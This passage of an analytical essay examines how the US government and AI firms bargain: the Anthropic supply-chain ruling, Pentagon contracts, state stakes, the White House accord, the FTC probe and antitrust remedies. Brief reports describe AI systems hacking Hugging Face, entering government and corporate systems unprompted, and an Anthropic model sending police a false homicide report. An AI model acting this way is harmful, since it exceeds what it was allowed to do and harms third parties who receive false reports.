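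The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and deferred to him on national security. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted two pieces of evidence: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at a government agency, and the company had said its terms of use ruled out a possible military operation. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

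The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Hegseth had also skipped the notice that the law requires before an exclusion, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court treated this as harmless error. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA requires malicious intent, which nobody had found.

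The majority's reasoning applies well beyond Anthropic, because every developer trains its own models and can update them, and nearly all models refuse some requests. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin's view seems more convincing for the wider measures, because an agency that only wanted a reliable supplier had no need to stop contractors from using Claude in their other work. According to CNBC, the Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after talks had collapsed. That weakens its claim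 of urgent danger, though it may have had no replacement ready.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta supports the petition (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to reject it (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

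The exclusion stands unless the full court intervenes. Contractors must remove Claude from military work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has tested that figure. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by listing on Nasdaq, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price. The next day, Michael repeated that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. The shares were already falling, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, complained about the timing.

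### The terms OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. OpenAI said it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. The extracts it published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

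The limits Anthropic sought differ from OpenAI's mostly in who decides what they mean. Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply even to lawful uses, whereas OpenAI's limits refer largely to existing law and policy, which the Pentagon interprets first. Pentagon policy doesn't forbid autonomous weapons outright. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, but some lawyers doubt that the published wording does this.

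OpenAI also kept control of its safety filters and runs the models in the cloud instead of handing them over, so it can still block a request. The D.C. Circuit later accepted a similar ability as a supply chain risk in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon evidently tolerates that ability in a supplier that has agreed to its general terms.

xAI accepted lawful use as the standard shortly before OpenAI did, and has announced no comparable limits. With two other labs willing to supply classified systems, the Pentagon could afford to lose Anthropic. Altman publicly opposed the designation, but his company still took the work.

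### Shares in Intel and a cut of Nvidia's exports

In August 2025 the government bought about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants that Congress had already set aside for Intel under the CHIPS Act, so the company gave up shares for money it had expected to get without doing so. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It has also bought shares in mining companies, including the rare earths producer MP Materials.

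Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* valued the Intel stake at $67 billion in July 2026, about seven and a half times what the government had paid. At that value, a 1% rise in Intel's share price makes the government $670 million richer, and the government can cause such a rise by placing an order or restricting a competitor.

Also in August 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips they sold to China. The government had blocked those sales on national security grounds a few months earlier. In December Trump offered to let Nvidia sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the government set up the charge as an import tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad.

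If Nvidia sold $10 billion of these chips, the government would collect $2.5 billion. The government also judges whether the sales are too dangerous, and it has a financial incentive to allow them because it earns nothing if it doesn't. But it also has more reason to stop smuggling, since smuggled chips bring in no revenue. It has probably collected little so far, because Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

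Congress has begun to ask about the smuggling. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that congressional investigators planned to interview Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its top lawyer on 1 and 2 December. A senior Democrat wants to know how Nvidia's most advanced chips reached China.

### OpenAI's requests and its offer

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop" the borrowing that pays for AI infrastructure. She withdrew the word within hours, and Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. But in October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers.

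A government loan guarantee can be worth a lot to an AI lab without appearing in the budget as ordinary spending. If a lab borrows $50 billion at 5% with a guarantee instead of 9% without one, it saves $2 billion a year. Taxpayers pay nothing unless the lab fails, in which case they may owe the whole $50 billion.

By July 2026, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI had proposed giving a 5% stake in itself, worth $42.6 billion at its latest valuation, to a public wealth fund. The proposal calls for Anthropic, Google and Meta to give similar stakes. Artvoice describes the talks with the government as early, while Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at 1% to 5% and reports that the talks had gone on for more than a year. Any deal would probably need an act of Congress.

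Altman presents the fund as a way to share the gains from AI. At OpenAI's current value, its 5% would give each American about $125 in shares, which is welcome but unlikely to change anyone's life. OpenAI might gain more from the fund. Artvoice reads the offer as a sign that the company wants the government as a partner rather than a regulator.

### How a regulator gains from owning shares

A government already has a large financial interest in every profitable company because it taxes the profits. If OpenAI makes $100 of taxable profit, the federal government takes $21 in corporate tax. A 5% stake would entitle it to another $3.95, which is 5% of the remaining $79. A safety rule that cost OpenAI $100 of profit would then cost the government $24.95 instead of $21, so the stake would increase its financial incentive to be lenient by only about a fifth.

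The bigger change is in how the government treats competitors. Suppose a regulation moves $100 of profit from OpenAI to a rival in which the government owns nothing. The government collects $21 in tax either way, but if it owns a stake in OpenAI, it loses $3.95 from the shift and so has a new reason to protect the company. Equal stakes in all the leading labs would remove the reason to favour one over another, but the government would still gain by protecting the group from a newcomer or a free open-weight model.

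This calculation probably understates the temptation. The government collects tax over many years, and only if a company makes money, while a share price responds the same day and a president can boast about it. Trump has called government ownership of AI companies "a beautiful thing". One advantage of a public stake over campaign donations and private favours is that everyone can see it. Olson's point about rulers with an encompassing interest also applies. A fund that owned a little of everything would lose when a monopoly damaged the rest of the economy, but the proposed fund would own AI companies, so it would gain from the monopoly.

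### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The companies promised to assess risks, use independent auditors and stop their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

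The accord appears to have no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which may be a serious threat after what happened to Anthropic.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. El Cronista names three other senior members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Michael from the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

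Trump said the Force's first task is to make sure America "continues to lead the World". He gave it no stated power to enforce the accord, but it has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to an Axios report relayed by Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the order.

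Clayton has pointed to finance as a model, because banking regulators worked with the industry to develop ways to measure risk. The precedent is mixed. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton later led, began letting five large investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. By the end of 2008, one had gone bankrupt, two had sold themselves to other banks, and the other two had become bank holding companies.

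The accord has since gained some deadlines. Members of the Force met the six companies on 3 December, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account of the meeting. The companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal controls and "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance. These dates will make failure easier to notice, but each company will choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

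The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force in November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group and will advise on proposals that avoid "burdensome regulation". It has asked prosecutors to notify it before they open AI investigations or seek charges. Such coordination is often sensible, since two offices can waste months on the same case, but it could also let someone close to the White House slow a case down.

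### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC can do much more than the Force because it can enforce an old law, the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have broken that law. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI systems had hacked Hugging Face. The inquiry became public on 30 September, the day after the accord.

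On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) calls that date the company's "IPO pitch day". People at other AI companies received similar demands. By early November the FTC had not accused OpenAI or Anthropic of anything.

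At least two incidents warranted investigation. Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had sent Philadelphia's police a false report of a homicide. OpenAI's models had interacted with several government websites without anyone at the company intending it. Ferguson says logs show that the systems were following instructions rather than acting on their own, and that the companies should therefore answer for the results.

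The FTC's independence is harder to judge. Ferguson attended the meeting where the companies signed the accord and sits on the Force that is following up on it. He has aligned the agency with Trump's priorities, though it has pursued cases against Meta and Amazon. The inquiry also covers METR, an independent research group that both labs have used to examine incidents. If the inquiry makes METR more cautious about publishing, the public could learn less about the labs.

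Unlike the accord, the FTC's demands for documents are legally enforceable, and a company that ignores them can end up in court. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, so the most likely penalty is an order restricting what the company does, with fines if it disobeys. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

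Keith (2026) points out in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that this probe is about consumer harm, while the FTC's 2024 inquiry into cloud companies' partnerships with labs was about competition. The FTC could therefore discipline the labs over runaway agents and leave the cross-holdings among them untouched.

### The five questions applied

| Episode | Who gives the orders? | Who pays? | Who profits? | Can either side refuse? | Who can hold them to account? |
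|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | The Pentagon, within its own contracts | Taxpayers | Rival suppliers | Both did, at a cost to Anthropic | Courts, which have split |
| Intel stake | Mostly Intel's directors | Taxpayers | Taxpayers and other shareholders | Intel could, but it needed the money | Congress, which never voted on the stake |
| Nvidia's exports | The government, through licences | Nvidia or its Chinese customers | Nvidia and the Treasury | Nvidia can give up the sales | Congress and the courts |
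| OpenAI's proposed stake | Not yet settled | OpenAI's existing shareholders | The public, and OpenAI if it gains favour | Both | Congress |
| Accord and Force | The president's appointees, without clear legal powers | The companies | The companies, if it keeps regulation away | Legally, yes | Auditors the companies choose |
| FTC inquiry | The FTC | Taxpayers, and the companies for their lawyers | Consumers, if it finds real harm | The companies can't ignore it | Courts |

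None of these episodes amounts to a merger of corporate and state power. In the only one that directly concerns physical force, the company refused and went to court. The accord looks weakest on accountability, because the same few officials promote the industry, buy from it and oversee it. Michael, for example, helps lead the group that oversees Anthropic's safety promises while arguing on television that the company is a danger to the military.

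Congress will soon be a stronger outside check. Democrats won both chambers in November and will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027. In late November, 27 House Democrats wrote to 12 technology companies, including Palantir, about their work for the Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement. Because they were still in the minority, they had little power to compel an answer.

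### Is the state subduing the firms?

The best evidence that the state is subduing the firms is Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. If the labs had captured the government, it wouldn't threaten to destroy one of the largest of them, and if it were an ordinary customer who disliked a supplier's terms, it would buy elsewhere. According to Artvoice, the government also held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic temporarily limit access to its most advanced models. Those steps are more ambiguous, since a government bargaining in good faith might also delay a model that is good at hacking.

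The threat resembles Göring's against the steel companies in 1937. Those companies gave in because no court would protect them, whereas Anthropic won an injunction and its executives kept criticising the government. If the full D.C. Circuit leaves the September ruling in place, the next company to refuse will have less protection.

### Are the firms capturing the state?

Those who think the firms are in charge can point to how little regulation the industry faces. When AI agents broke into other companies' systems over the summer, the government responded with a voluntary accord, and the Justice Department's task force has instructions to avoid burdensome rules. The industry's leaders also have easy access to the president, and some are among the country's biggest political donors.

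This argument doesn't easily explain what the labs say they want. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies called again for tighter rules on 30 November. Trump has ruled them out. One explanation is that other parts of the industry, such as the investors who want no state regulation, have more influence. Another is that the labs feel safe asking for rules they don't expect to get, or want rules that would burden smaller rivals.

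Every public fact so far has a possible explanation other than capture. Hellman and colleagues defined capture as shaping the rules through private payments to officials, and nobody has shown that a lab obtained a decision this way. Trump says he refused regulation because it would help China win, and that may be his real reason. OpenAI's offer of a stake could be a step towards capture, but it could equally be a payment to a ruler the company fears, or an ordinary exchange of shares for political support.

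### Or are they bargaining?

Governments have long bargained hard with industries they consider strategic. They buy shares in struggling manufacturers, trade export licences for concessions and call executives in to sign pledges. The Intel purchase and most of the accord fit this pattern.

The 3 December meeting fits best with the view that the government and the AI firms are bargaining. Anthropic attended two weeks after Michael had repeated that the company was a risk to the military. Officials set deadlines for the companies, but the wording was so soft that both sides must have negotiated it. The government could have given orders instead if it controlled the firms, and the firms could have avoided deadlines if they controlled the government.

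Bargaining explains the most episodes, but the government's bargaining position is unusually strong and the firms' positions differ widely. Competition helps explain why. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic because OpenAI and xAI were ready to supply similar models, much as Göring could threaten IG Farben with new competitors. Nvidia, which has no equal substitute, got permission to sell better chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. This evidence suggests that the government is strongest against the labs, which face the most competition, and has to offer more to Nvidia, which is closest to a monopoly.

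## What has broken such arrangements, and would it work for AI?

In the historical cases it was a government, not a competitor, that ended the arrangement. Parliament took over the East India Company's territory and army, Pennsylvania let the company police commissions expire, and the Allies split up IG Farben after defeating Germany. AI firms hold no charter or commission that a government could withdraw, so most of the remedies people propose for them are different. Each would interrupt a particular step between concentrated markets and concentrated force:

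| Remedy | Step it would interrupt |
|---|---|
| Break-ups, merger control and interoperability | AI markets becoming concentrated |
| Utility-style regulation | Dominant firms overcharging or excluding customers, and growing rich enough to buy influence |
| Public ownership or a public stake | Private owners turning profits into influence |
| Open-weight release | AI markets becoming concentrated, and governments depending on one supplier |
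| Legal limits on surveillance and military use, with auditors | Influence becoming a share in the use of force |
| AI systems that refuse unlawful orders | AI replacing people who might refuse |

### Standard Oil and AT&T

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of America's oil by 1880. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the company to leave the trust that ran it, but the owners reorganised under New Jersey's more lenient company law. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting the business into 34 companies.

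By then Standard Oil's share of refining had already fallen to about 64%, partly because rivals had found oil in Texas. The break-up left ownership as concentrated as before, since each shareholder received shares in all the new companies. Those shares rose in value and made Rockefeller even richer. Three years later, another company his family controlled helped pay the militiamen who fought the miners at Ludlow. A break-up can reduce market power and still leave owners with the wealth to buy influence or force.

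The break-up of AT&T did more for customers. AT&T ran most of America's local telephone networks, and the Justice Department sued in 1974, alleging that it used them to hold back rivals in long-distance calling. AT&T settled in 1982 and gave up the local networks in 1984. These were split among seven regional companies, which had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to under half by the late 1990s, and prices fell. But by the end of 2006, four of the seven regional companies again had the same owner, which had taken the AT&T name.

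AI is better suited to a separation like AT&T's than to one like Standard Oil's. If a frontier model costs $10 billion to train and a court splits a lab in two, each half has to raise $10 billion or fall behind. Separating a cloud business from a lab duplicates much less spending. It would also stop a company such as Google from favouring its own models when it rents out scarce chips, though customers could lose some of the savings from integration.

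American courts can't order this just because a firm is large. The law forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals, but a firm may keep one it won with a better product. If Nvidia's lead comes mostly from better chips, enforcers could challenge its bundling or its contracts but not the lead itself. Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy’s old bargain* relays Carvalho's call for a return to an older test of whether private concentration is compatible with democratic government. That test fits the worry about force better than one based on consumer prices, but it would give judges much less to measure, and a president could more easily use it against a company he disliked.

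### Six years of the Google search case

The Justice Department's case against Google shows how slow competition law can be even when the government wins:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The department sues |
| Autumn 2023 | Trial |
| August 2024 | Judge Amit Mehta rules that Google illegally monopolised search |
| Spring 2025 | Second trial, on remedies |
| September 2025 | Mehta decides the remedies |
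| February 2026 | The remedies take effect |
| January 2027 | An appeals court is due to hear the case |

Google was paying Apple, Samsung and others more than $20 billion a year to make its search engine the default on their phones, and Judge Mehta found that these deals shut rivals out. Nylen reports in *Google to appeal U.S. court ruling of illegal monopoly in search* that Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default status, as long as it puts the deals up for bidding every year. Mehta also banned exclusive deals and told Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Google's shares rose 56% in the months after the decision, so investors were evidently relieved.

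According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), Google had shared none of the data by May because the committee overseeing the remedy had not yet settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or who counts as a competitor. Google wants to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI, arguing that their products didn't exist in the period the case covers. In November the committee told Mehta that AI companies could receive Google's search results with a block on "grounding", or basing a chatbot's answers on them, which would remove much of the benefit (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

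Both sides have appealed. The states argue that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the appeals court will hear the case more than six years after it began. If the price of cheap AI models halves every 1.1 years, as Du estimates, it falls by about 98% over six years.

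Delay can also lose a case. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It lost in November 2025, largely because the judge thought TikTok had become a serious competitor in the meantime.

Blocking a merger is quicker than undoing one. Korinek and Vipra want regulators to have stronger powers to block mergers, because a buyer can absorb a start-up's secrets before a court reverses the purchase. It is unclear whether American enforcers would use such powers on AI. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said concentration in AI did not seem to be a problem "right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

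### Cross-holdings and open agents

Sharma wants enforcers to unwind the stakes that cloud companies hold in AI labs. The American merger guidelines of 2023 already cover minority stakes, and a separate law restricts when one person can serve on the boards of competing companies. Sharma points out that Microsoft executives discussed who should sit on OpenAI's board during its leadership crisis in 2023, which passive investors rarely do. He also thinks separating the companies would stop a failure at one from spreading to the others.

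Selling the stakes would leave the compute contracts in place, and Anthropic's alone are worth about $637 billion. It could also make new labs harder to start, since cloud companies are among the few investors that can fund them. A ban on new stakes above a certain size would avoid forced sales in a falling market, but Microsoft would keep its 27% of OpenAI.

Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to leave. Until 1968, AT&T generally barred customers from connecting other firms' equipment to its network. After the regulator overturned the ban, other firms began selling answering machines and modems. A similar rule for AI agents would let users move their stored preferences to a new supplier. If someone values her time at £15 an hour, cutting the time she needs to switch from ten hours to one reduces the amount by which her supplier can exploit her from £150 to £15.

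Colville fears that companies controlling agents could use people's access to essential services to coerce them politically. The threat is much weaker if people can change agents in an afternoon. But an agent that can spend money and read email is more dangerous than an answering machine. A bank that refuses to connect to one may therefore have a good reason, or may be using security as an excuse. The rules would need someone to certify which agents are safe.

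The European Union's Digital Markets Act already imposes interoperability duties on "gatekeepers", its term for the largest platforms. Korinek and Vipra doubt that it works fast enough for AI, because a company normally has to meet the size criteria for three years first. Interoperability also does not reduce the cost of training a frontier model.

### Regulating AI like electricity

Korinek and Vipra suggest that AI models may come to resemble public utilities, in which case developers might have to serve similar customers on similar terms. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage. A non-discrimination rule could require a developer to justify such unequal access, including when it restricts a model for safety reasons.

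Price controls look less useful while most prices are falling, and they can distort investment. Regulators often let a utility recover its costs plus a fixed return on its capital. If they applied this rule to an AI lab and set the return at 10%, they would let the lab earn $10 billion on $100 billion of data centres, or $20 billion on $200 billion. The lab would then have a reason to build data centres it doesn't need.

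The regulator may also start protecting the firms it is supposed to restrain. Between 1950 and 1974, the US Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic airlines and approved none. The established airlines knew the business best and had much to lose, while the companies kept out had no passengers to defend them. An AI regulator would also depend on the leading labs for expertise and would struggle to match their salaries.

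Access duties create a further problem when the customer is a government. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance because a supplier may normally choose its customers and terms. A strict duty to serve everyone would take away that choice. A utility law for AI would therefore need an exception that lets suppliers refuse surveillance and weapons uses. Without it, a law meant to limit monopoly power would also weaken a check on the government's use of force.

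### A single government project

A government could remove private owners by nationalising the leading labs or merging them into one project. No owner could then use AI profits to buy influence, and the country's labs would have no commercial reason to race one another. Voters can also remove a government, but they have no say in who runs OpenAI.

But the most capable AI would then be under the same command as the army and police. Staff could object to an order, but there would be no outside company to refuse it or sue over it. The project could also give a few people sole access to AI far better than anyone else's, which is one of the situations Davidson and colleagues fear most.

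America's nuclear programme is the closest precedent. In 1946 Congress gave control of it to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and no president or general has used the weapons to seize power. But the commission played down the danger of fallout to people living near its test sites. It also promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely because those two roles conflicted. The nuclear record may make a government AI monopoly look safer than it would be, because nuclear weapons are of little use for running a police state, while AI could be very useful for that.

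AI also costs far more than the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest that much every two and a half weeks in 2026. A government would probably have to take over existing companies or their data centres, since building its own would take years.

A more modest option is public computing capacity that universities and small labs can rent on equal terms. This would add a supplier without removing the others. Officials would still decide who gets the public chips, but a lab they turned down could rent from another supplier.

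### A stake for everyone

Public ownership can also mean giving citizens shares in companies that remain independent. Anthropic has proposed a related idea, capital accounts, as part of a package to deal with economic disruption, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Even if Americans owned all of OpenAI equally, each person's stake would be worth only about $2,500 at the company's latest valuation. The stakes would have to grow enormously in value, or cover many more companies, to give people economic independence.

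Who controls the votes matters more than who receives the dividends. A fund run by the government would give ministers a say in how the labs are run and a financial reason to protect them. Sharma objects that a government stake would weaken market discipline and inflate the AI bubble. If citizens held the shares individually, no minister could vote on their behalf. But millions of small shareholders rarely act together, so the founders would probably stay in charge.

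A broad stake can quickly become concentrated, as happened in Russia. In 1992 the government gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply to managers and investors. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would leave poor people with shares they can't use in an emergency.

Other proposals would strengthen citizens' influence directly. Policy Circle mentions giving workers seats on company boards, as in Germany, and choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens did for many of its offices. Legislators chosen by lot have no election campaigns for companies to finance, although companies can still lobby them once they are in office.

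### Giving the models away

Open-weight models let anyone with the hardware compete with the original developer. Korinek and Vipra note that free distribution is also economically efficient, because one person's use of a model doesn't leave less for others.

Open release also takes away the developer's power to refuse. A government that runs its own copy doesn't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't withdraw the model if police start using it against protesters. In 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama into a tool for intelligence work, although Meta's licence prohibited military uses. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Korinek and Vipra concede that open release would no longer be acceptable if models became dangerous enough.

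The benefits of openness are also unequal. A journalist with one computer and a ministry with 50,000 chips can download the same model, but only the ministry can use it to read everyone's messages. Openness spreads power most when compute is also widely available. A compromise is to release models only once they are well behind the frontier, when defenders have had time to prepare. That would still limit what developers can charge for older models, but it would leave the newest capabilities in few hands.

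### Limits on surveillance and weapons

Laws can restrict what a government does with AI regardless of who builds it. The United States has tried this with wiretapping, for example. After Senate investigators exposed illegal spying on Americans in the mid-1970s, Congress passed a law in 1978 requiring intelligence agencies to get warrants from a special court. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency monitor some Americans' international calls without these warrants, and several phone companies cooperated. The public found out in 2005, and in 2008 Congress protected the companies from lawsuits over their cooperation. The law failed because a president and a few companies could secretly ignore it together.

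Existing laws also leave large gaps. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The bill would have addressed much of Anthropic's concern about surveillance, but the Senate never voted on it. The EU's AI Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, but it doesn't apply to military or national security uses.

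Auditors could help uncover secret violations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they could examine training as well as finished models. They might notice someone building a hidden loyalty into a model. But an evaluator paid by the lab it examines has a conflict of interest. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000 and approved accounts that hid the company's debts. Funding audits through a levy on all the labs, with a public body choosing the auditors, would reduce this conflict.

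The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules gave much more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on who would assess the models or how. If Congress passed it in that form, the state rules could disappear before anything effective replaced them. Auditors inside a lab also can't see how an army uses the model on classified systems, so someone would need access to those systems too.

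Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Soldiers already have this duty, but they don't always fulfil it. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians, while a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and some of the villagers to protect them. A developer that could reliably train a model to act like Thompson could put that model in every unit. But the model may lack the information to tell a massacre from a lawful attack, and a government could retrain the model or buy a different one.

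American law currently discourages suppliers from building models that refuse orders, because the September ruling in the Anthropic case lets the Pentagon treat a model's refusals as a supply chain risk. Congress could reverse this by requiring military AI to refuse a short list of plainly illegal orders, such as firing on peaceful protesters, and by making it a crime to remove that restriction. Courts and inspectors would still have to enforce the law against the people who command the army.

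### Would fewer labs be safer?

Many of these remedies aim to keep more labs in business, but more labs may make AI less safe. Korinek and Vipra warn that competition can lead developers to cut corners on safety research. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled an AI race in which each team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions, and found that adding teams can raise the risk of disaster.

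How close the labs are in capability also matters, not just how many there are. Two labs with nearly equal models might race harder than five with a clear leader. A monopolist would have no one to race, but it would also lack a competitor whose safer product might push it to improve its own. And merging labs to slow the race would concentrate the market, which carries political risks.

A slowdown could ease the race without reducing the number of labs, but no lab wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July urging Washington to back an international system for slowing development. In September Amodei proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Miller's *4 Paths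 To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed variations of the proposal within hours.

Critics suspected the labs of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing it down. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science advisory council, called the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel.

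The critics' argument does not depend on Amodei being insincere. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to take customers from each other, and end up with the same market shares as before. Agreeing to skip the model would have saved each lab $10 billion. Both would gain from that agreement even if the model were perfectly safe, so their willingness to sign it is weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

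### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements between rivals to limit output, as illegal without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a joint pause in this group. The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange it:

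| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Small, because rivals can keep going |
| Each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test can also stop the others | Larger, if most labs join |
| The labs sign a binding agreement with each other | High | Large, if they can verify it |
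| Congress orders all frontier developers to stop at set thresholds | Very low, because they are obeying a law | Large at home, if the government enforces it |

If labs privately agreed to a pause, the features that would make it work, such as commitments, verification and penalties, would also be evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a valid defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its members had to avoid price competition because cheap engineering could endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a lab that loses in court could owe customers three times their losses.

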